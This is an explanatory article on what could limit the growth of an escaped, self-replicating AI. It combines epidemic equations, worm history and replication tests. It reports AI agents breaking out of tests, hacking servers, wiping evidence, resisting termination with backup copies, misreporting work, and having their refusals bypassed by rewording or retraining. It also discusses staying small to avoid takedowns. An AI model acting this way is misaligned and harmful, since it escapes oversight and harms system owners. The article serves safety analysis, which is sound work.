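# What could limit the growth of an escaped AI

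## What an escaped AI is and what it needs to keep running

An escaped AI is an AI system that keeps running and copying itself outside the control of its developer or any other person. It pays for its own computing or steals it. No case is known as of early December 2026. The possibility drew wide press coverage that summer, after AI models being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI companies, got into outsiders' computers.

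An escaped AI is a serious concern because it could copy itself. A technician can fix one runaway program on one machine, but if the program copies itself, and the copies do the same, it may spread to thousands of machines before anyone understands what it is. *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species* (Perrigo, 2026) likens the danger to an animal or plant let loose in a new country. Invasive species often spread fast at first and then run short of food or room, or meet a predator. Whether an escaped AI would meet similar limits, and how soon, depends on what it needs to keep running.

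### Models, weights and agents

The kind of AI model at issue is a very large mathematical function. Training repeatedly adjusts the numbers in that function, using huge amounts of text and other data. The final numbers, stored in a file, are the model's weights. For practical purposes the weights are the model, because anyone who has the file and enough compute (processing power and memory) can run it. A model with 9 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 18 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer. A model with a trillion weights takes up about 2,000 gigabytes, and running it requires a cluster of specialised chips. Compression can shrink both to about a quarter of their size, with some loss of quality.

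Companies usually keep the weights of their best models on servers they control and sell access over the internet, so customers can send requests and get answers without receiving the weights. Other developers publish the weights. Anyone can download and run these open-weight models, and the developer can't recall them afterwards.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks, from writing text to writing software. By itself, a model only turns an input into an output. To make an agent, a programmer wraps the model in ordinary software that gives it a goal, carries out the actions it proposes (opening a web page, running a program, sending a payment), feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step. An escaped AI would have to be an agent, because a file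 of weights on a disk does nothing. A "copy" here means one running instance together with the computing it uses.

### Replication and adaptation

The usual technical name for the worry, "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA), comes from Kinniment and colleagues' *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The term covers acquiring resources, making copies of oneself, and adapting to new difficulties in the outside world. Kinniment and colleagues built four simple agents and tested them on 12 tasks related to these abilities, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks. Even so, they offered little reassurance about the next generation of models, meaning those with roughly a hundredfold increase in effective computing. They also expected that further training of existing models could produce much more competent agents, even if that training wasn't aimed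 at replication.

They were also concerned that once a system has these abilities, it may become much harder to put bounds on what else it can do. A laboratory tests a model with a certain budget and a certain set of tools, and the results may not apply once the system can get itself more of both.

Of the three abilities, only adaptation separates an escaped AI from older self-copying software. A computer worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine without human help, traditionally carries a fixed set of methods. It stops spreading when defenders fix the security flaws it relies on. Zhou and Freeman (2026) point out in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* that an AI replicator could figure out unfamiliar devices on its own. A measure that stops a worm might therefore only delay an AI, which complicates nearly every argument about what could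 limit its growth.

Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues later divided the problem into four parts when they built RepliBench, a set of tests for these abilities. An AI has to obtain resources, copy its weights out of the place where its developer keeps them, install itself on new computers, and keep running there for long periods. Stealing the weights may well be the hardest part for a closely guarded model, but an open-weight model can skip it because anyone can download the weights. So the first escaped AI could be a weaker open-weight model rather than the most capable model of its day.

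Persistence is the hardest part to study. Researchers can watch an agent set up one or a few copies inside a closed network, but they can't responsibly release it to see how the thousandth copy fares against banks, police and security firms. People therefore mostly make assumptions or argue about the step from a few copies to very many, which is where any limit to growth would act.

### Breaking in, breaking out and escaping

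Headlines in 2026 used "rogue" and "escaped" for events that had little in common. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, proposed four types: breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. Breaking in means that an AI gets into someone else's system without permission, through technical means or trickery. In the ordinary sense of the other terms, an AI breaks out when it gets past the barriers its developer or tester put around it, and escapes fully when it no longer depends on that developer or tester at all. Infiltration suggests an AI that holds a trusted place inside an organisation and uses it to work against the organisation. Sourbut says the first two types have already happened and describes full escape and infiltration as "hypothetical but perhaps nearby".

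An AI can break into other systems with or without first breaking out of its own environment. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models did both in July 2026, leaving a closed test environment and using stolen credentials to enter the servers of Hugging Face, an AI startup. Anthropic's models broke into real systems without having to break out. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), Anthropic's instructions described a simulated environment with no internet access, but a misunderstanding with an outside partner had left the environment connected, and the models treated real systems as part of the exercise. Fortune (2026) reported another case, found by Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, in which agents running on Anthropic's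 Mythos model had created fake profiles, attacked service providers and then wiped the evidence.

Experts disagree about how much these incidents prove. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) placed three of them at Level 2 on its scale of loss-of-control risk and stressed that nobody had specifically authorised what the models did. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told the Associated Press that the agents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and blamed very lax security around the tests. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne called the Hugging Face attack negligence.

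The objection is reasonable against claims that machines have a will of their own, but the definition of an escaped AI doesn't depend on motive. If an agent keeps copying itself to pursue a task that a person gave it, and that person can no longer stop it, it has escaped as fully as an agent with aims of its own. The sceptics have a stronger point about the test conditions. The barriers were weak, and as Axios notes, both companies were testing models without the extra safeguards used on public versions. Escaping under those conditions is poor evidence that a model could survive outside for months while people search for it.

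### Three ways to run

An agent that has only broken out still runs on its developer's machines, so the developer can stop it by shutting them down. To avoid this, it needs compute from somewhere else, which it might get in broadly three ways. These differ in how much compute, access, money and concealment they require.

The first is to run its own weights on rented computers. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of new technologies, described this route to the Associated Press. An AI system contacts a company that rents out computing, finds a way to run there, and then no longer depends on OpenAI or whoever made it. Either it pays for the service or, Aguirre said, the people who are paying "just don't know that you're there". This route gives the AI the best hardware, enough for a large and capable model, but it also has the most other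 requirements. The AI needs its weights, an account with the provider or the use of someone else's, and a steady income, because the rental charges continue for as long as the copy runs.

The company that owns the machines can cut off any customer, so Aguirre's conclusion that there would be "no one to turn you off" is true of the developer but not of that company. The AI is protected because the company has no reason to cut it off. A copy on rented hardware therefore has to keep passing for an ordinary paying customer.

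On the second route, the AI runs its weights on hijacked machines, so it pays no rent. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a prototype computer virus built by researchers in Toronto, in Cambridge and at the software company ServiceNow. The virus uses an AI model to get into machines, then runs the model on their graphics processors to work out how to reach the next ones. Zhou and Freeman, of Anthropic, consider a more modest version that would run on household devices such as smart ovens and cheap television boxes. They expect it to be slow, with a population that doubles over days, and hard to shut down because it has no central point of control.

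An AI that runs only on hijacked machines hardly needs money, but it has trouble getting good hardware. Most machines that are easy to hijack are small and can hold only small models, which are likely to be worse at spreading. Several machines can share one large model, but then that copy fails when one of them drops out, unless it can recover. The AI also loses access to machines as their owners update, restart and discard them, so it must keep finding new ones just to stay the same size. And it has to hide from the owner of every machine, whereas an AI that rents its hardware has to satisfy only a few companies.

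In the third arrangement, the agent has no copy of the model's weights. It consists of the surrounding software, its stored notes and a password or key. For every decision, it sends a request to a company's model service. Such an agent can run on almost any computer and use the strongest models for sale, but it has to pay for each request or use someone else's account. It is also the least independent of the three, since the company that runs the model receives every request and can refuse the next one. This counts as an escape, though a debatable one, as long as nobody who could stop the agent knows about it.

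An escaped AI could combine these arrangements, or switch when one became difficult. It might begin on a stolen account with a model service, earn some money, and then rent machines to run an open-weight model. A limit that blocks only one arrangement may push the AI to another, probably a slower or less capable one, without ending its growth.

### The position in December 2026

Models have broken out of tests, but no self-sustaining population of escaped AIs is known. News from October and November doesn't appear to have changed this. At the end of November, *“The AI Escaped” Is Four Different Stories* (Miner, 2026) traced the year's escape headlines to four sources, none of them an AI that supports itself: an AI that exploited weak containment, a misconfigured test, a flaw in the trust between a coding tool and its host computer, and a controlled study.

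No case has been confirmed, but one could have gone undetected. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what AI can do. If that is right, the lack of a confirmed case is still decent evidence against a large population, which would probably leave traces on many machines and in many accounts. It is much weaker evidence against a handful of careful copies.

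Several people close to the technology expect this to change soon. Zhou and Freeman think small models may be months away from replicating on household devices, though Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) notes that their tests were simplified and left out some security steps. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that a swarm of AI agents capable of taking over the internet could be six to 12 months away. Other experts the Associated Press consulted found that far-fetched because the internet is so divided. The two sides disagree more about what would happen to an AI's copies than about whether it could copy itself.

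Six things might limit the number of copies. For each, it matters whether the pressure rises as the copies multiply and whether a more capable AI could get around it. Every copy costs money to run, so a population that supports itself can grow only while its copies earn more than they spend. A finite number of machines can run a capable model, and paying customers already use many of them. Companies that rent out computing power or sell access to models check customers' identities and suspend suspicious accounts. Security firms, device makers and police hunt for networks of hijacked machines and disable them. Banks, payment companies and cryptocurrency exchanges can freeze the money an AI would use to pay its bills. Other AIs may also compete for the same machines and income, some of them working for defenders or criminals and some perhaps escaped themselves.

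## The arithmetic of growth and removal

An escaped AI stops growing when it loses copies as fast as it makes them. Epidemiologists have had equations for this balance since the 1920s, and computer scientists later used them to study computer viruses and worms. The equations need only a few quantities, and they show why one measure may remove a great many copies but hardly slow the population's growth, while another can hold the population at a fixed size.

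### Steady losses and fixed obstacles

Call the number of copies N. Each copy makes g new copies a day (the growth rate), and a share d of all copies disappears each day (the removal rate). The number of copies gained or lost per day is then

dN/dt = (g − d)N

If g is larger than d, the population grows exponentially. If d is larger, it shrinks towards zero.

A population that doubles every five days when nothing removes copies has a growth rate of ln(2)/5, or about 0.139 a day. This doubling time fits Zhou and Freeman's expectation that an AI on household devices would double over days. If defenders remove 10% of the copies each day, the population still grows, doubling every 18 days. If they remove 15%, it halves about every two months. The size of the population doesn't affect whether it grows or shrinks, because gains and losses are both proportional to it, but removing 10% of a million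 copies takes far more work than removing 10% of a hundred.

Crawley and Tanaka (2026) derive the same equation from hacking attempts in *Ecology of AI Agents*. In the simplest version of their model, each agent independently tries to add more agents, and a constant share of agents disappears per round of attempts. If a success adds two agents on average and a fifth disappear per round, the population grows only when more than one attempt in ten succeeds. Here too, starting with more agents doesn't change the success rate needed for growth.

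A fixed obstacle works differently. Suppose an AI can't copy itself until it has stolen its weights from its developer. Until then g is zero. Once one copy has the file, every later copy can use it, and the theft drops out of the equation. An AI that never manages the theft never grows, but for one that does, the obstacle was only a delay. (A task that each copy has to repeat, such as opening an account, is another matter: it lowers g for good.)

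### Losses that rise with numbers

Defenders may well remove a larger share of copies as the population grows. More copies leave more traces, prompt more complaints and give security firms more samples to study. The simplest way to put this into the equation is to let the removal rate be proportional to the number of copies, so that d = kN. Then

dN/dt = gN − kN²

At low numbers the second term is tiny and the population grows almost exponentially. As N rises, losses catch up with gains. They are equal when gN = kN², which gives the ceiling:

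N* = g/k

Nobody has measured k for an escaped AI, so any figure is only an illustration. If k is 0.00001, defenders remove 1% of copies a day when there are 1,000 copies and 10% a day when there are 10,000. With the five-day doubling time, the ceiling is 0.139/0.00001, or about 13,900 copies. A population that starts from one copy reaches half the ceiling in 69 days and 90% of it about 16 days later.

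At the ceiling, defenders shut down about 1,900 copies a day and the AI replaces all of them. This sort of negative feedback therefore contains a population without eliminating it, but it can still help a lot. *System Dynamic Model for Computer Virus Prevalence* (Abdelaz and Wahba, 2002) simulated ordinary viruses and made warnings between users spread faster as infections rose, and the level of the epidemic fell significantly.

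The same curve appears if the removal rate stays constant and the growth rate falls instead, because machines run short or copies compete for the same paying work. But once growth stops, copies limited by scarcity may remain undisturbed for years, while copies limited by removal are still constantly getting caught.

If defenders remove a constant 10% of copies a day, on top of a removal rate that rises with the number of copies, the ceiling falls to (g − d)/k, or about 3,900 copies. A constant removal rate too low to stop growth by itself can therefore still lower the ceiling a lot.

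A security team has limited people and hours, so it may be able to remove only a fixed number of copies a day, however many exist. If it can remove 100 a day, the AI shrinks when it has fewer than about 720 copies and grows when it has more. Above that number, the share removed falls as the population rises, which is the reverse of negative feedback. A rising count of shutdowns is therefore poor evidence that defenders are gaining. They need to know what share of the copies they are shutting down, which requires a decent estimate of how many exist.

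### Repeated takedowns

Defenders often act in bursts, with months of preparation and then a coordinated action on one day. Suppose a population doubles every D days and defenders cut it every T days. Between two cuts it multiplies by 2^(T/D). A cut that removes a share c leaves 1 − c. The population is smaller after each round than after the one before only if (1 − c) × 2^(T/D) is less than 1, which means

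c > 1 − 2^(−T/D)

With a cut every 30 days and a doubling time of five days, the population doubles six times between cuts, growing 64-fold. Each cut has to remove more than 63 of every 64 copies, or about 98.4%, to shrink the population.

| Doubling time | Share each cut must exceed, monthly cuts | Share each cut must exceed, weekly cuts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 98.4% | 62% |
| 10 days | 87.5% | 38% |
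| 20 days | 65% | 22% |

If an escaped AI's population doubles every five days, a takedown that removes 90% of its copies sets it back about 17 days. Repeating that takedown every month would still leave a net increase of more than sixfold each month. Smaller cuts made more often work better. A ceiling on the population doesn't lower the share that defenders must remove each time, because a population cut far below its ceiling regrows at nearly full speed. Cuts that fall short of that share can keep the average population down, but they won't eliminate it.

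In March 1992, computer viruses went through something like a single large cut in numbers. *Computer Viruses* (White, Kephart and Chess, 1995) describes how news reports predicted that the Michelangelo virus would wipe hundreds of thousands or even millions of hard disks on 6 March. People queued round the block for anti-virus software, and with it they found some copies of Michelangelo and about three times as many of another virus, Stoned. Reports of infections jumped in the two weeks before the date, dropped for a few months afterwards, and then rose again. Police and companies have since taken down many botnets, and the results are more relevant to an escaped AI.

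### Evidence from viruses and worms

The best test of these equations is ordinary malicious software, which has copied itself across real networks under the eyes of people who were counting. Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White of IBM applied epidemic equations to it in 1991. In their model, as Chakrabarti, Wang and colleagues set it out in *Epidemic Thresholds in Real Networks* (2008), each infected machine can infect the machines it is linked to, and infected machines get cleaned at a constant rate. Write g for the infection rate per link times the average number of links, d for the cleaning rate and M for the number of machines:

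dN/dt = gN(1 − N/M) − dN

The infection dies out if g is less than d, the epidemic threshold. Above that threshold, it levels off at M(1 − d/g) machines, so a virus that spreads five times as fast as people remove it should end up on 80% of the M machines.

The threshold helps to explain why most viruses of that period failed to spread. Of the thousands of known viruses that White and colleagues counted, fewer than 10% had appeared in real incidents among the several hundred thousand PCs they monitored. *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993) attributes this partly to viruses being below the threshold. Even successful viruses took months or years to become widespread, because people mostly swapped disks with the same few colleagues.

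Kephart and White's version assumes that machines have roughly similar numbers of links, but real networks often have a few hubs with very many. Chakrabarti and colleagues showed that the general threshold is the inverse of the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links. This eigenvalue rises with how densely the best-connected machines are joined, so an infection can survive around hubs at a cleaning rate that would end it in a network with more evenly distributed links.

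The Code Red worm attacked web servers that ran Microsoft software with a particular flaw. Its first version, which appeared on 13 July 2001, had a bug that made every copy try the same sequence of addresses, so the copies kept attacking the same machines and the worm did not spread far. A corrected version spread on 19 July. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) reports that it infected 359,104 machines in about 13 hours, with more than 2,000 new infections a minute at the peak. The bug is an example of a fixed obstacle, which seemed to contain the worm until someone removed it.

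Stuart Staniford, a security researcher, posted a model of the outbreak that same night, calling it "late night, hasty math". The finished version, by Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, uses the equation

da/dt = Ka(1 − a)

where a is the share of vulnerable servers that the worm has infected and K is the number of servers that one infected machine finds per hour at the start. It is the ceiling equation again, with the supply of vulnerable servers as the ceiling and no removal at all. With K at 1.8 an hour, it produced an S-shaped curve that matched the traffic one site had recorded. The rise was exponential at first, then slowed as copies kept hitting servers that were already infected, and it had flattened a few hours before the worm switched itself off at midnight, as its author had programmed it to do.

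The fit is good but rough. A K of 1.8 implies a doubling time of 23 minutes, while a later paper by some of the same researchers gives 37 minutes. Moore and Shannon found that the top of the measured curve departed from the model, partly because owners had repaired or disconnected machines during the day. In *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, Zou, Gong and Towsley extended the model to include those countermeasures and the congestion that the worm caused.

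Code Red shows that growth hits a ceiling when targets run out, but not that removal keeps pace with growth. The limited evidence suggests that it doesn't. *Peer to Peer Networks for Defense Against Internet Worms* reports that owners patched about 15,000 machines in eight hours at a steady pace. That is about 31 a minute, compared with 2,000 infections a minute at the peak. Repairs over a longer period had more effect. When Code Red resumed spreading on 1 August, having survived on machines whose clocks were wrong, K had dropped to 0.7. Staniford and colleagues inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable systems in the 11 days between outbreaks. The worm still spread again, but more slowly and among fewer targets.

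The Slammer worm, which struck database servers on 25 January 2003, spread so fast that its own traffic slowed its growth. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) reports that it doubled every 8.5 seconds at first. The worm fitted into a single small packet of data, and each infected machine sent out packets as fast as its connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *Slammer Worm Dissection* (2003) that in about three minutes the copies were making more than 55 million infection attempts a second and had filled the available bandwidth on parts of the internet. New copies then had to compete with old ones for the same connections, and growth slowed abruptly.

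Congestion limited how fast Slammer's copies could search for new machines. This was true negative feedback, but it hardly helped. The worm still infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and at least 75,000 in all. The number of vulnerable machines still set the limit on its total spread. Many sites began to block its traffic within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly everything it could. A pressure that rises with numbers therefore has to become strong while the population is still small enough for people to live with.

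An AI model is far larger than Slammer and would spread far more slowly, which would give defenders time. But an AI could find new ways into machines that owners had already repaired, which would raise the ceiling in the Code Red equation.

### How capability moves the ceiling

The first question about each limit is whether it gets stronger as copies multiply, meaning that it removes a larger share of them or leaves less for each to grow on. The second is whether the limit weakens as the AI becomes more capable, which can be asked assuming either that defenders stay the same or that they adapt.

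If defenders don't change, but a more capable AI copies itself twice as fast and is half as easy to catch, g doubles and k halves. The ceiling, g/k, rises fourfold, from about 13,900 copies to about 55,500, and the population reaches half the new ceiling in 39 days. If defenders also remove a constant 10% of copies a day, the same improvement raises the ceiling ninefold, because the old growth rate was only just above the constant loss. The effect on takedowns is even greater. When the doubling time falls from five days to two and a half, a monthly takedown must leave no more than one copy in 4,096 to stop the population from growing overall, compared with one in 64 before.

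If the defenders get similar AI and it restores k to its original value, the ceiling is only twice its original level. If it makes them twice as effective as they were at the start, k doubles along with g and the ceiling returns to 13,900 copies, though the escaped AI reaches it in half the time. Equal capability on both sides doesn't guarantee that outcome, because an advance that speeds up copying need not speed up removal by the same factor.

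The Slammer worm gives some reason to doubt that better AI would be enough to protect machines. A researcher had found the flaw it exploited six months before the outbreak, and Microsoft had issued a patch before the flaw became public, but tens of thousands of machines still lacked the patch. Better AI would help defenders find flaws and write patches, and it might help install them, but it wouldn't by itself make owners act.

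### What the equations leave out

The equations treat a population as a smooth quantity, which is reasonable for ten thousand copies but misleading for three. Rohloff and Basar note that worms spread randomly, so two outbreaks of the same worm can go differently. If each copy reproduces at a rate of 0.139 a day and faces a 0.10 daily risk of shutdown, the population grows on average. But by the standard result for such a process, the chance that a single copy's line dies out is the shutdown rate divided by the reproduction rate, d/g, or 72%. If there are ten copies at the start, the chance that all ten lines die out is about 4%.

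Even Slammer could have started slowly. Moore wrote to a mailing list of network operators that the worm might have needed up to an hour to find its next victim if the first infected machines had been on slow home connections. *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms* (Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi, 2005) used a model of this kind, which follows each copy's chance of leaving descendants, to design a defence that stops worms in their early stages.

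Chance matters more when a few copies do most of the spreading. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated harmful content passing between AI agents through shared material. Of the agents infected early enough to have time to pass it on, 43% infected nobody, while the top fifth caused 62% of the spread. A population this uneven is more likely to die out early than an even one with the same average growth. An escaped AI may therefore fail several times before one attempt takes hold, and those failures would be weak evidence of what happens after a success.

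Cooperation could produce a similar threshold without any luck. In Crawley and Tanaka's fuller model, agents pool their discoveries, so their chance of success rises with their number. In one example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time but need 20% to offset their losses, so they die out. A group of more than about 463 equally capable agents grows. More capable agents have a lower threshold. The model assumes a constant loss share and no shortage of machines, and Crawley and Tanaka call it a toy theory. The exact threshold means little because it depends on how much extra agents help, which is uncertain. Crawley and Tanaka estimated this from results for one, four and 16 agents on a test of writing software attacks, and got values from 0.025 to 0.069 at different settings. Across that range, their formula puts the threshold anywhere from about 90 agents to nearly 1,800. If such a threshold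 exists, though, a takedown only has to push the population below it, and the remaining copies will dwindle without further cuts.

The removal rate also doesn't show how losses are spread over time. Two populations could each lose an average of 10% of their copies a day. One loses exactly 10% every day, while the other has a one-in-ten chance each day of losing everything. At a growth rate of 0.139, the first keeps growing, but the second has about a 4% chance of lasting a month. Real events that strike every copy at once would be rarer than that, but copies of one AI have a lot in common. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that shared prompts and model versions can make failures cluster. A defender who finds one reliable way to recognise a copy may be able to recognise them all. An AI could reduce this risk by making its copies differ, though this would take effort.

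Finally, the equations assume that an AI copies itself as fast as it can, but it might choose to grow more slowly or stop. Staniford and colleagues described a worm that spreads slowly, disguised as normal traffic, and argued that it could take over more than 10 million machines. With the k used above, an AI that stopped at 500 copies would lose two or three a day and could easily replace them. A limit that tightens as copies multiply would hardly affect such a small population, and defenders might never notice it. But every copy would have to keep to the policy of staying small. If one abandons it and doubles every five days, its descendants will outnumber the rest in about 45 days.

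## How well AI systems can copy themselves in tests

The most direct evidence on the growth rate, g, comes from replication tests, contained experiments in which researchers tell an AI to copy itself, or to do part of that job, and count how often it succeeds. To see what such a count can show, it helps to split g into three parts:

g = a × s × p

Here a is the number of attempts a copy makes per day, s is the share of attempts that reach a suitable machine (one that the AI can get into and that can run the model), and p is the chance that an attempt on a suitable machine leaves a working copy. Nearly all the tests measure p. Researchers usually set s to 1 by giving the AI a suitable machine, and they rarely let anything remove the copies.

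### Testing the skills one at a time

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *RepliBench*, a set of replication tests, in 2025. It has 20 families of tasks covering the four abilities that Black and colleagues set out. One task asks the agent to sign up for a cloud account, with simulated email and text-message checks. Another asks it to get model weights out past security measures of varying strength. In the task closest to real spread, the agent has to install a copy of itself on another machine in a small network, and that copy then has to do the same. All the tests ran in a closed environment, with imitation payment processors and cloud providers where possible.

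AISI tested seven leading models. The best one scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when only the hardest versions counted. The scoring is generous, because one success in ten tries is enough to pass a task. A model with a 6.7% chance of success on every try would score 50%. Ten tries are realistic for installing software, where a model can usually try again after a failure, but much less realistic for an identity check, where a provider might ban the account after the first bad document.

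The models did best at tasks with clear interfaces, such as ordering a machine of the right size from a cloud provider or sending cryptocurrency. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They failed the identity check completely, and they struggled to get weights past the more realistic defences and to build an installation from scratch that kept running. Some failures had little to do with skill, as when models noticed they were in a simulation and refused to go on, skipped steps that looked unethical, or reported work they hadn't done.

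If a model fails when the steps of copying itself are tested separately, it probably can't do the whole job. A model that passes may still fail at the whole job, because the chances of success at each step multiply. With a 60% chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13% of the time.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, compares models on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by mid-2025 two models exceeded 60%. They were still strongest at getting money and compute, and weakest at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI thought they were unlikely to succeed in real conditions, and it had no evidence of a model trying to replicate unprompted.

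These scores describe models that are now more than a year old, because AISI's posts up to late October 2026 deal mostly with hacking, containment and oversight. Tests by other groups suggest that installation, the weak spot in 2025, no longer holds back the best models.

### Copying when access comes free

Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) at Fudan University in Shanghai tested self-replication from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They put each of 32 open-weight models inside the same simple agent software. Each system got ten tries at one instruction, which was to log in to a service, obtain a fresh machine and start a working copy of itself there. Eleven of the 32 succeeded at least once, and two of them succeeded in seven of their ten tries. A model with about 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a mid-range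 home computer, succeeded three times.

These results conflicted with reports from OpenAI and Google DeepMind that their own, generally stronger models could complete only a few of the key steps. Pan and colleagues suspected that the companies' agent software had held the models back, but the companies had published too little about it for anyone to check. Every score in this area depends on both the model and its agent software, so better software can raise a score without any new training.

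Pan and colleagues removed most of the difficulties. The instruction gave the target machine's address and password. The system's own files included a script for starting the model, although the researchers left some necessary packages off the installation list so that the AI would have to notice they were missing. The target machine was a walled-off section of the same physical server, with a suitable graphics processor set aside for it. A try counted as a success if the copy responded to a greeting, so the main experiment didn't check whether the copy could make another. It does show that by early 2025 fairly ordinary open-weight models could move their own weights and start them up when given access to the target machine.

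The team then made it harder for one of the larger models to copy itself to the target by removing essential software, blocking the network ports that the copy needed, or leaving too little disk space. The AI still succeeded, in some cases by shutting down other programs or deleting existing files. This is a kind of adaptation, but an owner would probably notice missing files, so a copy that deletes them is less likely to last. In another trial, the researchers told the AI to keep its process from being killed, and it set up a background program that restarted it whenever they stopped it.

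Two studies by Shanghai AI Laboratory researchers test AIs while something removes copies, which the Fudan team's main test did not do. In *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), an agent must keep a service running on a cluster, a group of machines under common management software, while an outside process keeps cutting the number of running instances. In one successful case, the agent first added more instances to the same installation, but the process kept cutting them. The agent then started a separate backup installation, which escaped the cuts. In one of the failures, an agent kept adding instances to the installation being cut until the end. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report on 13 newer models, uses a similar scenario with a persistent threat of termination.

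More than half of the models in the 2025 study tried to copy themselves under this kind of pressure, according to a later summary by researchers at Palisade, an AI safety group. The growth equations treat g and d as independent, but here a rise in removal triggered the copying. If an escaped AI behaved the same way, a partial takedown would achieve less than the equations imply. The evidence for that is thin, though, because the agent already had free access to the cluster and the outside process was a fixed routine that didn't search for the backup.

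### Breaking in first

*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) describes the Palisade researchers' own test, in which the agent had to gain access itself instead of being given it. The researchers set up a web server with one deliberately easy flaw and told the agent to break in, copy a complete model and its agent software across, and start them. A run succeeded if the new copy answered requests. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments. The table gives the results against the first target for three generations of Anthropic's Claude Opus and three open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

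| Model | Runs without a refusal | Took full control of the server | Left a working copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 97% | 81% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |

OpenAI's models made a similar jump. GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 produced no working copies in a combined 132 runs, while GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, produced one in 12 of its 36 runs.

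The third column accounts for much of the fourth. Opus 4 took full control of the server every time but left only two working copies, mostly because it failed to transfer the very large weights file. Opus 4.5 usually transferred the file and often started the model program, but the model then seldom answered. So the improvement over those nine months was almost entirely in installation, the stage at which AISI had found models weakest in 2025. Breaking into a server this easy was no longer the problem for any of the three models.

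Opus 4.6 had no access to its own weights, which are on Anthropic's servers, so it copied Qwen3.5-122B. Each copy would then reproduce at Qwen's rate, so the 81% is not a growth rate for Claude. To reproduce at its own rate, Opus would first have to steal its weights and then find hardware that could run them, and the test included neither step. Air and colleagues offer the figure as an estimate of what open-weight models may achieve as they catch up, which seems a fair use.

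Qwen3.6-27B is the better guide to present growth because it actually copied itself, using a single data-centre graphics processor. It succeeded in 16 of 48 runs (33%), so its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 47%. It beat a previous-generation Qwen model more than four times its size, which suggests that the machine an escaped AI needs is getting smaller.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of a machine after a successful run, started the copy there and pointed it at a new target with a different flaw. With Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% on the first hop to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. The details don't suggest that each generation was worse than its parent. On both later hops, the copies took full control of the target in well over 90% of runs, more often than on the first. They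 failed afterwards, while moving and starting the model. Each hop also had a different target, and chance may account for part of the fall because the numbers of successes were small (nine, ten and six).

The most striking result comes from a single run with Qwen3.6-27B. Air and colleagues rented four machines from three providers on three continents, put vulnerable web applications on three of them, and gave one prompt to an agent on the fourth. The agent broke into the next machine, installed a copy of itself there and passed on the prompt. That copy did the same, as did the next one, all without human help. Making the three copies took 2 hours and 41 minutes, after which the researchers stopped the experiment. Each copy attacked only the next machine in line, so the number of copies rose by one about every 54 minutes instead of doubling.

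All these percentages leave out runs in which the model refused. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs on the first hop and in 327 of 421 on the third. If refusals count as failures, its success rate on the third hop is 1.4%. In a population of unmodified models, refusals like these would cut g sharply. But they are a weak, fixed obstacle, because a different wording of the task often got round them, and anyone with open weights can retrain the model once so that neither it nor its copies refuse.

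The targets were easier to break into than almost any system in real use. Each had one simple flaw and no defensive software, and anyone who got in could get login details for the whole machine. The prompt named the target, which had the graphics processors the model needed. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with such processors. They measured p in the formula and expect s to be the main limit.

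### A worm on a closed network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues got closer to measuring actual spread by letting copies choose their own targets (*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, 2026). The Toronto team built the prototype virus that Clark described and released this worm on an isolated imitation of a company network with 33 virtual machines: servers, workstations and small connected devices. They ran the worm 15 times, for seven days each. On average, it correctly identified a flaw on 31.3 of the machines, took full control of 23.1 and got a new copy running on 20.4. The longest lines of descent reached seven generations.

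The worm used an open-weight model from 2025 that fits on one graphics processor. Guan and colleagues attribute much of its success to the software they built around it. The agent kept making mistakes when it installed its own code, so they wrote tools to do most of the installation. With those tools, it installed its code on 88% of the machines it had taken over. Installation was another fixed obstacle, which people removed in this case. A more capable model could probably write such tools itself, judging by how well Opus 4.6 managed without them.

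The worm could also use security flaws that became public only after its model's training ended. It took control in 41 of 67 attempts on three machines with such flaws when given the published notices about them. An AI with this ability could raise the ceiling in the Code Red equation.

#### Reading the growth curve

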